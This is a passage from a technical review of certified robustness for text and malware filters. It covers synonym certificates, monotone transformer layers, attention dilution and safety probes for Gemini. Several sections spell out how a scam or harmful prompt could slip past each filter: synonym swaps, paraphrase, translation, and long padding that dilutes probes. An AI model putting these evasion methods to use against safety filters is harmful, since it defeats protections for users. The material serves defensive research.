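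The paper's evidence is therefore only empirical, and it is weak on evasion. Giri and colleagues rewrote malware with PyMetaEngine, a tool that changes a program's code but not its behaviour. The ordinary detector still caught 99.80 percent of the rewritten files, and the smoothed one caught 99.86 percent. The two differed greatly only when the researchers also added random noise to the features. With noise in 40 percent of the groups, the ordinary detector caught 84.1 percent and the smoothed one 99.6 percent. But the smoothed detector had trained on similar noise, and an attacker would choose changes that lower the score instead of making them at random.

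## Guarantees against swapped words

Certificates for a limited number of edits allow any replacement word, but usually cover only a few edits. Much of the research on text classifiers instead assumes that the attacker may replace every word in a text, but only with words from a fixed list of synonyms. For example, the list might allow "cheap" to be replaced with "inexpensive" or "affordable", but not "expensive".

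The number of possible texts grows quickly with the number of words that can be swapped. If ten words each have five alternatives, each position has six options, counting the original word, which makes 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible texts. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed up to eight alternatives per word and calculated that the median film review in the IMDB collection has 10³¹ versions.

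One way to avoid checking every combination of swaps is to merge interchangeable words into a single feature, as Li and Vorobeychik did for spam detection. But synonym lists link words in chains. When Jia and colleagues grouped every word with its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore allow each word to be replaced only by a neighbour of the original word, and certify each text separately.

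### Finding the lowest possible score

The worst case is easy to find for a filter that adds up one score per word. Suppose the filter flags a text if the sum of these scores and a bias of −0.7 is above zero. The table shows the range of scores that the allowed words give at each position of a three-word text.

| Part of the score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Second word | 0.2 | 0.8 |
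| Third word | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Bias | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Total | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The attacker does best by choosing the lowest-scoring word at each position, which gives a total of 0.3. That is still above zero, so the filter flags every version and the text is certified. For ten words with six options each, this method looks up 60 numbers instead of scoring 60 million texts.

The result is exact for this kind of filter, because the choice of one word doesn't affect the score of another. If the bias were −1.1, the lowest total would be −0.1, and the attacker could evade the filter by writing that version.

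### Passing the ranges through a neural network

A neural network represents each word by a list of numbers, called its word vector. For each position in the text, Jia and colleagues take the vectors of all the allowed words and record the lowest and highest number at each place in the list. They then pass these ranges from layer to layer up to the final score, much as the PDF malware detector does. Some networks for text also multiply two inputs together, and the range of the product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of the inputs' limits.

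This technique is called interval bound propagation. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied it to text at about the same time, for swapped characters as well as synonyms.

As with the PDF detector, the calculated ranges can be too wide, and here the problem starts with the word vectors. Suppose a position has two possible words, with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two numbers in each vector add up to 1, but treating them as separate ranges from 0 to 1 allows any sum from 0 to 2.

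Each further layer can make this worse. If two inputs, a and b, each lie between −1 and 1, a layer that computes a + b and a − b gives results between −2 and 2. The next layer takes half the sum and half the difference of those results, which gives a and b again. Their true range is still −1 to 1, but the calculation gives −2 to 2 because it treats a + b and a − b as if they could vary independently. Repeating this pair of layers six times would make the calculated range 64 times too wide. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the method gave no usable result for BERT, a language model with many layers, because the ranges grow exponentially with depth.

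Jia and colleagues kept the ranges narrow by including them in the training objective, as in the PDF study. They also added a layer that rearranges the word vectors before calculating the ranges, so that the allowed words fit more tightly into a box. Without that layer, no network had certified robustness on more than 52.2 percent of film reviews.

They tested several small networks on two tasks. One was to decide whether an IMDB film review is positive or negative. The other, from the SNLI dataset, was to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the second sentence. Neither task has a harmful class, so the results are certified accuracies instead of certified detection rates.

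| Task | Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Film reviews | With ranges | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Sentence pairs | Ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Sentence pairs | With ranges | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The attack searched for misclassified versions of a text by repeatedly combining and altering promising ones. This search can miss some, so the true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns, which differ by less than one point for film reviews. The certificate takes 5 seconds for 1,000 reviews, while the attack takes more than three hours.

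Training on copies of each review with randomly swapped words was far less effective. It raised accuracy under attack to 35.2 percent, but certified accuracy was still only 0.3 percent.

### Voting on copies with random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses randomized smoothing to avoid the difficulty of certifying deep networks. The method makes many copies of a text, replaces each word at random with one from a set of related words, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy, and takes the most common label. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with BERT.

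The proof relies on synonyms having similar replacement sets. Suppose the attacker swaps ten words, and each new word shares 98 percent of its set with the word it replaced. The probability that all ten random replacements come from the shared parts is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. When they do, the original and altered texts produce the same copies, so the swaps can change at most about 18 percent of the vote. With two classes, 69 percent of the original vote is then enough for a certificate.

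A hundred such swaps could move 87 percent of the vote, which is too much for any certificate. SAFER can still certify long reviews because many swaps don't affect the vote. To build a word's set, it follows the chains of synonyms that start from the word and keeps the 100 closest words. If a chain contains no more than 100 words, they all have the same set, so swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote.

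The maximum size of the sets involves a trade-off. These results are for a small network on film reviews:

| Largest set | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 words | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With larger sets, synonyms share more of their replacements, and the gap between the two columns shrinks. But the copies also contain more words barely related to the original text, so the classifier makes more mistakes.

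With BERT, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.4 percent on film reviews. An ordinary BERT model was 91 percent accurate without an attack but 20.1 percent accurate under one. On Amazon product reviews, SAFER's certified accuracy was 24.9 percent, compared with 14.0 percent for the interval method of Jia and colleagues.

These figures depend on the synonym list as well as the method. The interval method certified 74.2 percent of film reviews in its original test and 79.7 percent in the comparison by Ye and colleagues, who used a different list. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports 76.5 percent on film reviews for a method that combines ranges and voting. It describes this as the best result in its comparison, but SAFER's published figure is higher.

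### Reordering, inserting and deleting words

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended smoothing to word reordering, deletion and insertion. It alters the copies in a similar way to the attacker. It shuffles words to protect against reordering, blanks out words for deletion, and both shuffles words and adds random noise to their vectors for insertion. For synonyms, it chooses close ones more often than distant ones.

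The next table gives the best certified accuracy for BERT on each dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT, no attack | Synonyms | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 93.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 94.4% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 91.5% | 89.6% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

The paper doesn't report how large an edit these figures cover. Some are higher than the ordinary model's accuracy, so they may include texts certified against very small changes. Zhang and colleagues show separately that certified accuracy falls as the edits get larger and then drops abruptly to zero.

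Each kind of edit has its own measure of size. For synonyms, the measure is the sum of each replacement's rank in a list of synonyms ordered by closeness to the original word. A limit of 200 lets the attacker replace every word in a 50-word text with its fourth-closest synonym. For deletion, a limit of 2 lets the attacker delete up to two words.

The measure for insertion is a distance between word vectors, so it is much harder to relate to real attacks. With a limit of 2, the BERT model withstood about 53 percent of random insertions when the new word was among the five closest to the word it displaced, and about 11 percent when it was among the 50 closest. A spammer adding good words has no reason to choose such close ones, so this certificate would probably cover few good word attacks.

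The paper's main result is an average certified accuracy of 81.7 percent against five published attacks. For this figure, Zhang and colleagues tested altered texts that had already fooled an ordinary classifier. The certificates therefore cover further edits to these texts, while the correct answers on the texts themselves are only test results.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not clearly improved on these guarantees. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) limits how steeply a network's output can change as its word vectors change. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit how quickly that slope can change. Let δⱼ be the change in input number j, Mⱼ the steepest possible slope in that direction and Tⱼₖ the limit on how the slope for j changes with input k. According to their theorem,

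change in output ≤ Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

But Mⱼ already bounds the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid limit by itself. The second sum is never negative, so adding it can only weaken the certificate. That sum may still be useful as a training penalty, since smoother networks may be harder to attack.

The paper reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7 percent on a set of questions from Yahoo! Answers, but this figure is the accuracy under one attack, measured only on questions the network had already classified correctly. Without an attack, the network classified only 63.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 72.6 percent for an ordinary network. If the 90.7 percent rate holds for the whole test set, the network would classify about 57 percent of all questions correctly under attack. The earlier method scored 67.3 percent, and if that figure covers all questions,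 as its other results suggest, the new method did worse. Both papers use small networks, and S-GBT covers only swaps that keep the text the same length.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, aim at large language models. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance and removes all but a fixed number.
2. The method makes many copies of the shortened text and replaces random words with similar ones.
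3. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. A language model classifies the remaining copies, and the vote determines how many changed words the certificate covers.

The certificate depends on a factor γ, between 0 and 1, which is smaller when the replacement step restores the text's meaning more reliably. Suppose the shortened text has 20 words, each copy keeps five of them, and the attacker changes two. At least one changed word survives in 45 percent of the copies. With γ = 1, the attack could shift the vote by up to 45 points, so certification with two classes requires about 95 percent of the vote. With γ = 0.5, it requires only about 72 percent. The theorem holds for a smaller γ only if the replacement step is that reliable for every edit the attacker might choose, including edits chosen to make it fail.

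The other steps also leave gaps. The certificate counts changes to the shortened text, but a single swap in the original could alter the model's ranking and so change several of the words it keeps. A swap could also change which group of copies is the largest. Wang and colleagues prove that grouping extends the certificate if it moves votes towards the winning class, but they don't prove that an attacker can't make it move votes away from that class.

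### What the synonym list decides

A proof against swapped words covers exactly the swaps on its list of allowed swaps. In the vocabulary that Jia and colleagues used, 24,389 of the 50,000 words had no synonyms, so the proof assumes that the attacker never changes them. The proof also doesn't cover slang, code words or new misspellings such as "vi@gra" unless someone adds them to the list. Ye and colleagues leave words outside the list to future work, and Bouri and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's list.

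Researchers usually build these lists automatically by looking for words with similar vectors. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences, so both Jia and colleagues and Ye and colleagues used vectors adjusted to keep opposites apart. Jia and colleagues also used a language model to rule out swaps that make a sentence much less natural, such as a synonym for the wrong sense of a word.

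Some swaps between words with similar vectors still change a text's meaning. Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT to check whether texts altered by the TextFooler attack kept their original meaning. It labelled the meaning as unchanged for 85 percent of film reviews but only 58 percent of news texts. ChatGPT may be wrong in some cases, but the figures suggest that similar vectors are weak evidence of similar meaning.

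A certificate covers every swap on the list, including those that change a sentence's meaning. If the list treats "shoot" and "film" as synonyms, a filter certified on the threat "I will shoot your dog" must also flag "I will film your dog". Removing the pair avoids this false alarm, but the proof then no longer covers swaps in sentences where the two words really are interchangeable. Lists that vary with the sentence, like those of Jia and colleagues, can reduce the problem, but the guarantee then depends on how well a language model separates good swaps from bad ones.

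### Why paraphrase escapes

Paraphrase can change every word and the structure of the sentence while keeping the meaning. Take a harmless request:

- Original: "Please send me the report before noon."
- Paraphrase: "I need that document by midday."

A synonym list might pair "report" with "document" or "noon" with "midday", but it wouldn't pair "please" with "I", and one-for-one swaps can't turn seven words into six. The proof therefore doesn't cover the paraphrase, even though any reader would understand it as the same request.

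The sentences have no words in common, so their edit distance is seven (six substitutions and one deletion). An edit-distance certificate like the one Huang and colleagues developed would have to cover seven edits. But seven edits can turn the original into any text of up to seven words, including "The cat slept on the sofa today". A filter with this certificate would have to classify all those texts the same way, making it useless for short messages.

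Longer texts have more room for edits, but rewriting them thoroughly also takes more edits. The accurate version of the spam filter had a median certificate of ten edits, and rewriting a whole message usually changes far more words than that.

Zhang and colleagues leave paraphrase out of their attacker model partly because rewording a whole sentence often changes its meaning. This is a weaker reason now that language models can paraphrase well. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses one model to rephrase sentences while keeping their meaning and tone, and another to discard the paraphrases that fail to do so. It uses the rest to test and train guard models, which judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe, but it proves nothing about other paraphrases. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) found that paraphrasing reduced the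 accuracy of a classifier for AI-generated text more than swapping synonyms did.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) offers a certificate for "paraphrase stability" in systems that turn texts into vectors and compare them. For each text, the designer lists some edits that keep the meaning, such as changing a sentence from active to passive, and others that change it, such as adding "not". The certificate holds if every edit that keeps the meaning moves the vector less than any edit that changes it.

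The calculation is rigorous, but the designer has to write both finite lists in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover paraphrases outside them. The designer could instead use a language model to check whether any new text means the same as the original, as in *Guarding the Meaning*, but the guarantee would then fail whenever the model was wrong, and an attacker could search for paraphrases that it misclassifies.

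## A language model with monotone layers

A monotone spam filter scores each word regardless of context, whereas a language model processes each word in the context of the others. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the two by making part of a language model monotone. In one test, their model was much harder to disrupt than an ordinary one, but it has no robustness certificate because the part that combines words is unconstrained.

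### Monotone steps between ordinary ones

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called its state, and updates these states layer by layer. An attention layer adds to each token's state a weighted average of information from the tokens around it. A feed-forward layer then processes each token's state separately.

Cooper and colleagues constrained only the feed-forward layers. They assume that certain directions in the space of states have a meaning, such as how serious a described risk is. A designer can look for these directions by training simple classifiers on pairs of prompts, one of which makes a stronger statement than the other. For a token with state h, the new layer calculates

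F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah)

in three steps:

1. A fixed table of weights, A, measures how far h lies along each chosen direction.
2. A small network, g, turns the measurements into updates. All its weights are positive, because training adjusts an unrestricted number v and the network uses log(1 + eᵛ) as the weight.
3. A second table, A⁺, converts the updates into a change to h. It reverses A, so measuring the change gives back exactly g(Ah).

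Now compare two states, h and h′, where h′ measures at least as high as h in every chosen direction. Since g is monotone,

AF(h) = Ah + g(Ah) ≤ Ah′ + g(Ah′) = AF(h′)

The layer therefore keeps h′ at least as high as h. Cooper and colleagues left attention unconstrained so that the model could handle negation and exceptions there, where words interact. The feed-forward layers can strengthen a meaning but can't cancel it.

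### The summarization test

Cooper and colleagues applied this design to T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters, and trained it to summarize texts. They compared it with the released T5-small and with a version that had ordinary feed-forward layers and was trained on the same additional data. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures their overlap with reference summaries.

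The main attack, HotFlip, replaces up to five tokens of an article. It chooses which tokens to replace and what to replace them with by using the model's gradients, which show how the error would change if the numbers that represent a token changed slightly.

| Model | ROUGE-L, no attack | HotFlip success | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small as released | 26.6 | 69% | 0.42 |
| Additional training, ordinary layers | 25.0 | 63% | 0.35 |
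| Additional training, monotone layers | 24.2 | 19% | 0.14 |

The abstract compares 19 percent with 69 percent, but 63 percent is the fairer comparison because the model with that result had the same additional training. The attack results come from 100 news articles, which is enough to rule out chance for so large a gap. The quality scores come from 200 articles, and the difference of 0.8 points between the last two models is within their margins of error. On a second set of 200 articles, the scores were 13.3 and 12.9. Summary quality therefore seems to drop only slightly, although the monotone model also ended training with a higher loss (2.54 against 2.21), meaning that it assigned lower probability to the reference summaries.

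The definition of a successful attack is less clear. Cooper and colleagues first define it as a drop of more than 10 percent in ROUGE-L, but they present the results as the share of articles whose loss rose by more than 10 percent. The numbers fit the second definition. The ordinary model's loss rose by an average of 0.35, reported as 16.2 percent, which implies a starting loss of about 2.2. The monotone model's rose by 0.14, or 5.2 percent, which implies a starting loss of about 2.7. The attacks may therefore have made the reference summaries less probable without making the models' own summaries much worse. The percentage rule also slightly favours the monotone model, because its starting loss is higher and must rise further for an attack to count as successful.

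### What could explain the improvement

The experiment can't show that monotonicity caused the improvement, because Cooper and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with the same layers and unrestricted weights. The new layers can change a state only along the chosen directions, and that restriction alone might reduce the effect of replaced tokens, even if the weights could be negative. The paper doesn't state how many directions were used.

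Cooper and colleagues' own explanation is that monotone layers weaken the gradients that HotFlip follows. Some units in a neural network respond less and less as their input rises. With non-negative weights, once such a unit in g has stopped responding, raising the measurements can't make it respond again. They don't specify which type of unit they use, and this effect would not apply to units that replace negative totals with zero, because these keep responding at the same rate however high the input gets.

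If this explanation is right, the monotone model may be less robust than the results suggest, because weak gradients make damaging replacements harder to find but don't rule them out. In Kouzemtchenko's malware tests, distillation also hid the information an attack needed, yet most of the apps modified to evade another network still evaded the distilled one. The corresponding test here would apply replacements found on the ordinary T5 to the monotone T5. HotFlip used the monotone model's own gradients, but Cooper and colleagues report no attack designed to work without those gradients or to exploit the unconstrained attention layers.

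The second attack added the same short sequence of tokens to the start of every article. It raised the loss by less than 1 percent for all three models, so monotone layers had almost no room to help. The evidence of robustness therefore comes entirely from attacks that replace tokens, while a monotone classifier's guarantee covers attacks that add them.

The published results also come from a single training run of each model, although the paper's appendix describes five runs. Repeating the attack with different random seeds gave identical results, which suggests that the attack involves no randomness and that the repetitions added no information.

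Summarization also differs from screening. Any change that makes a summarizer's output worse counts as a successful attack, whereas an attacker trying to evade a filter has to get a score below a threshold while keeping the text useful. HotFlip's replacements don't have to preserve the article's meaning. Cooper and colleagues describe their model as more robust to jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse, but they report no test with harmful requests.

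### Why the whole model isn't monotone

A chain of monotone steps is monotone, but a single non-monotone step can break the guarantee, so Cooper and colleagues claim monotonicity only for the feed-forward layers. These layers satisfy part 2 of the two-part condition from Gimenez and colleagues for the measurements they receive, but nothing ensures part 1, that adding text can only raise those measurements.

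Attention is the main obstacle. It gives each token i a relevance score eᵢ and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token i = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

The output is the average of the tokens' values, weighted by these shares. Suppose the only token that carries evidence has a value of 1, all others have 0, and all relevance scores are equal. With 4 tokens, the output is 0.25. If the attacker adds 12 more, it falls to 0.0625. A monotone layer can't restore the lost evidence, because its result for 0.0625 can't be higher than its result for 0.25.

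*LaPA²* (2025) calls this effect attention dilution. It reports that as a model wrote more, the share of attention on the start of the text fell roughly in inverse proportion to the length.

Tokens with higher relevance scores resist dilution for longer. If the telling token's score exceeds all the others by δ, its share is exp(δ) / (exp(δ) + n − 1). Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, as it read about 4,000 tokens of code. The gap averaged 5.7 and reached 14.8 in one part of the model. These gaps give the following shares:

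| Tokens in the text | No gap | Gap of 5.7 | Gap of 14.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.25% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 96% |

The table assumes that every other token has the lowest possible score. An attacker would instead add tokens that attract as much attention as the telling token, which brings that token's share closer to the values in the "no gap" column.

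Veličković and colleagues prove that, if the vocabulary is fixed and attention covers the whole text, each token's share of attention approaches zero as the text grows. They trained a small model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6 percent on sets of 16, 70.1 percent on sets of 512 and 12.4 percent on sets of 16,384.

Dilution doesn't always change the result. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) explains that a layer can learn to ignore the values of irrelevant tokens, and that a later normalization step, which rescales each state to a standard size, can then restore the evidence. But normalization isn't monotone either. For example, dividing the pair (3, 4) by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). If added text raises the 4 to 6, the result is about (0.45, 0.89), so the first number falls from 0.6 to 0.45 even though its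 input is still 3.

Added tokens can also have negative values, which cancel evidence instead of diluting it. Cooper and colleagues compare their design to a monotone Boolean circuit, which combines inputs with "and" and "or" and allows "not" only at the inputs. But a "not" at the inputs has the same weakness as the spam feature "does not contain *meeting*", which a sender can lower by adding the word. Attention can pass on a signal that falls when the attacker adds a word, and the monotone layers will pass that drop on to the output.

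### Dilution in a filter for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind encountered the problem while building filters for cyberattack requests to Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes, small classifiers that take the language model's internal states as input. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on attack requests placed before, after or within large amounts of harmless code. Their long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

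| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Largest values | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Largest values, 20 channels | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest-scoring window of 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

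Both kinds of average missed most of the long attacks. Keeping the largest values, as MalSets does, prevented this but caused more false alarms, since a million tokens provide many chances for a high value. The window method averages each group of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average, so one stray token has less effect. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

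### What monotonicity under insertion would cost

Sharper attention reduces dilution but doesn't make a model monotone. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a method that multiplies relevance scores by s × log n, where n is the length of the text. A token that leads the others by δ then has a share of

n^(sδ) / (n^(sδ) + n − 1)

which grows with length if sδ is above 1. With the starting value of s = 0.43, a lead of about 2.3 is enough. But an attacker can add a token with an even higher relevance score and a value of 0, which takes the attention away from the telling one. The same is true of hard attention, which copies the value of the single most relevant token.

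Attention would be monotone under insertion only if it added up evidence without dividing it into shares. Sarangi and colleagues prove that a model is monotone if it turns each element into non-negative numbers, adds them up and applies a monotone network to the totals. Such a model processes each word without its context. A designer could allow some context by also adding up evidence from pairs of words, but then each later layer would need non-negative weights too, and the model could not use normalization. It could use the order of two words but not the distance between them, because an insertion can change the distance. Long harmless texts would also tend to get high scores, as large apps do in detectors that use sums.

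Other designs might avoid some of these restrictions, but they would all face the same limit on what they can express. Call a flagged text minimal if deleting words from it never produces another flagged text. By Higman's lemma, a filter has only finitely many minimal flagged texts, as *On the state complexity of closures and interiors of regular languages* (2014) explains. A filter that is monotone under insertion is therefore equivalent to a finite list of minimal texts, and it flags a text exactly when the text contains all the words of one of them in order, with any other words in between. If the filter flags "I will shoot you", it must also flag "I will not shoot you" and "I will shoot you an email". As with the rules for single words, even a very long list can't make exceptions for negation, quotation or a different sense of a word.

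A model can keep much more of its ability to use context if the guarantee covers only text added at the end. In many language models, each token attends only to earlier tokens, so added text doesn't change the states of the tokens before it. A probe that keeps the largest values, or the highest-scoring window, would then be monotone for endings of any length, provided that the original text still divides into the same tokens and the probe is applied only to the sender's text. Kramár and colleagues don't claim this guarantee, but it follows from the design of their probes if the underlying model works this way. It would give the same protection as checking every beginning of a prompt with erase-and-check, but with a single run of the model. However, later text could never lower the score, even if it showed that the earlier text was harmless, and text placed before the request could still lower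 the request's score, because the request's tokens attend to it.

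## What carries over to text screening

Many of these guarantees come from research on malware, where the attacker has to keep a program working. People who write spam, scams or harmful prompts have more freedom, because they only need a reader or a chatbot to understand the text.

### One scam message under each certificate

A short scam message might read, "Your parcel is waiting. Pay the small customs fee at the link below." Suppose several filters with different certificates all flag it, and the sender looks for a version that passes.

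A word filter without negative weights might give "parcel", "pay" and "link" a weight of 1 each and "fee" a weight of 1.5, with a bias of −3.2. A message containing all four words then scores 1.3. The sender cannot lower this score by adding a page of friendly news or reordering the words. But replacing "fee" with "charge", which has no weight in this filter, lowers the score to −0.2, and the message passes.

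Erase-and-check covers any amount of text added after "below" if it checks every prefix of the message. The version for scattered tokens covers up to d tokens added anywhere. Neither version covers replacing "fee" with "charge", because erasing tokens can't restore the original word.

CERT-ED, which votes on copies of a message with most words deleted, covers every kind of edit, but this message is too short for it. When 90 percent of words are deleted, a quarter of the copies of a 13-word message are empty, so a filter that passes empty texts can certify at most two edits. No other deletion rate raises that limit. To certify even two edits, the filter would have to flag more than nine in ten non-empty copies. About half of the non-empty copies contain only one word, such as "the", so in practice the filter would probably certify no edits. Certificates can be larger for longer messages, and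 the median on the SpamAssassin collection was six edits at the same deletion rate.

A certificate for synonyms could cover swaps between "parcel" and "package", "small" and "minor", and "fee" and "charge". These swaps produce eight versions of the message, and the proof can cover all of them. But Huang and colleagues point out that a certificate covering only substitutions no longer applies if the attacker inserts a single word.

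Finally, the sender could write "We couldn't deliver your package. Tap here to settle the outstanding charge", or translate the scam into Spanish. No certificate covers these versions, though a good filter may still flag them because they resemble other scams.

The same pattern holds for texts in general:

| Sender's move | Word filter without negative weights | Erase-and-check, every beginning | Erase-and-check, scattered tokens | Random deletion (CERT-ED) | Synonym list |
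|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append | any amount | any amount | up to a stated number | up to a stated number | not covered |
| Insert | any amount | not covered | up to a stated number | up to a stated number | not covered |
| Delete | not covered | not covered | not covered | up to a stated number | not covered |
| Substitute | not covered | not covered | not covered | up to a stated number | any amount |
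| Reorder | any amount | not covered | not covered | up to a stated number | not covered |
| Paraphrase or translate | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered |

"Any amount" in the last column applies only to swaps on the list. For random deletion, moving a word counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion. A paraphrase that changes only a few words counts as a few substitutions, so random deletion may cover it, but a thorough rewrite of a message usually exceeds the limit.

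A designer could run several of these filters and flag a message if any of them does. Each certificate would still hold, but none might cover a combination of moves. For example, no column of the table covers a sender who appends 500 words and also changes "fee" to "charge". A word filter without negative weights would cover this combination if it treated "fee" and "charge" as one feature. This would work for any number of added words and swaps, but only for swaps between words that the designer has merged.

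A certificate can cover more kinds of edit without reducing accuracy. Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED, which certifies against insertions, deletions and substitutions, with RanMASK, a similar method that masks words instead of deleting them and certifies only against substitutions. On the SpamAssassin collection, with 90 percent of words deleted or masked, both had a median certificate of six edits. Accuracy was 97.8 percent for CERT-ED and 97.7 percent for RanMASK.

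Text-CRS, the smoothing method from Zhang and colleagues, has separate certificates for synonym swaps, reordering, insertion and deletion. However, Huang and colleagues report that, measured by edit distance, these certificates cover no edits for texts of more than two words. Text-CRS can certify robustness to replacing a word with a close synonym, but a sender can replace it with any word.

### A message only has to keep its meaning

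An attacker can't simply delete the call that encrypts files from a malicious program, because the program would stop doing its job. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* calls this a slight advantage for the defender and notes that spammers face fewer restrictions. The paper's attacker model excludes completely rewritten spam.

The paper argues that the guarantee is still useful because it rules out the easiest attack. Spammers who can no longer succeed by adding good words have to remove or disguise the words that give them away, which takes more effort. This argument was stronger in 2018, when rewording thousands of messages took a person a lot of work. A language model can now reword a short message in seconds. It can rewrite code too, but the attacker has to check that the program still works, whereas anyone can see at a glance whether a scam message still makes sense.

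A scam has to give the recipient a way to follow a link, call a number or send money, or the scammer earns nothing. The scammer can change these details but can't omit them all. A filter could therefore have one feature for "contains a link, phone number or payment details", just as Incer and colleagues used one flag for all packers. This feature is hard to remove, but it is weak evidence of a scam because shops, banks and charities include these details too. Words such as "customs fee" are stronger evidence but are easy to replace. An insult or a threat doesn't need a means of response, so it may have no feature that its author can't change.

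### When added words make a text harmless

Suppose the courier company sends its customers a warning:

"Some of you have received this text: 'Your parcel is waiting. Pay the small customs fee at the link below.' We did not send it. Please delete it."

If a filter is monotone under insertion, adding words to a blocked message can't get it through. A bank's warning that quotes a scam in full contains every word of the scam in the original order, so such a filter has to either block the warning or let the scam through.

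Programs rarely cause this problem. A game that also steals passwords is malware, even if the game itself works well. Jorgensen et al. and Herzog et al. both build their detectors on the assumption that an item is harmful if any part of it is. That assumption often fails for texts, because the surrounding sentences can change what a part means. Herzog et al. acknowledge that a monotone detector couldn't tell malicious apps from harmless ones if the malicious apps differed only by lacking signs of harmlessness. The scam likewise differs from the warning only by lacking such signs.

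How much this matters depends on where the filter is used. If an email service receives 1,000 copies of the scam for every five warnings that quote it, flagging both loses only five harmless messages. On a forum for fraud victims, people might quote the scam 1,000 times for every five times a scammer posts it. A monotone filter would then make fewer mistakes by passing both, and so would offer no protection against this scam. Content moderation often resembles the forum, since news reports, complaints to moderators and posts that object to an insult all repeat the harmful text.

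A designer might want to exempt texts that say "We did not send it". A scammer could add that sentence too. The scam would fail if recipients read it, but the scammer could put it at the end of a long message, where few people would see it. The exemption is safe only if the filter can predict whether recipients will read the sentence and believe it. None of the certificates in the table covers that prediction.

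An exception based on the sender is safer. If the email system can verify that a message came from the courier company, the filter can lower the message's score and remain monotone in the text. For the same reason, SpamAssassin kept a few negative rules for hard-to-forge features. This exception would let the company's warning through, but a customer who forwards the scam to a friend to ask whether it is real could still be blocked.

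### Steps between the text and the score

A filter usually cuts, splits and rescales a text before scoring it. If added words can remove evidence in any of these steps, the guarantee fails even when the scoring function is monotone.

Jorgensen and colleagues tested a filter that builds one compression model from spam and another from legitimate mail, then labels a message by which model compresses it better. By default, the filter read only the first 2,500 bytes of a message. After the researchers appended 500 good words to half of the spam, the filter caught 70.2 percent of all the spam when it read up to 5,000 bytes and 62.7 percent when it read up to 10,000. It did worse at the higher limit probably because the lower one had cut off many of the good words.

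The same limit helps a sender who puts harmless text first, since the scam may then fall outside the part the filter reads. A monotone filter that reads only the start of a message keeps its guarantee for appended text but loses it for text inserted before the scam. One remedy is to flag every message that exceeds the limit. This rule is monotone because adding words can't make a message shorter, but it blocks long legitimate messages. Another remedy is to screen long messages in pieces.

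**Splitting into tokens.** Added characters can merge with their neighbours, so a token that a filter looks for may disappear. CERT-ED avoids part of this problem by splitting the text at spaces and randomly deleting words before the language model tokenizes the rest. Its proof holds however the model does this. Splitting at spaces suits English, but a Chinese sentence has no spaces and would count as one word. Random deletion would then remove whole sentences, so a designer would need to split Chinese text another way.

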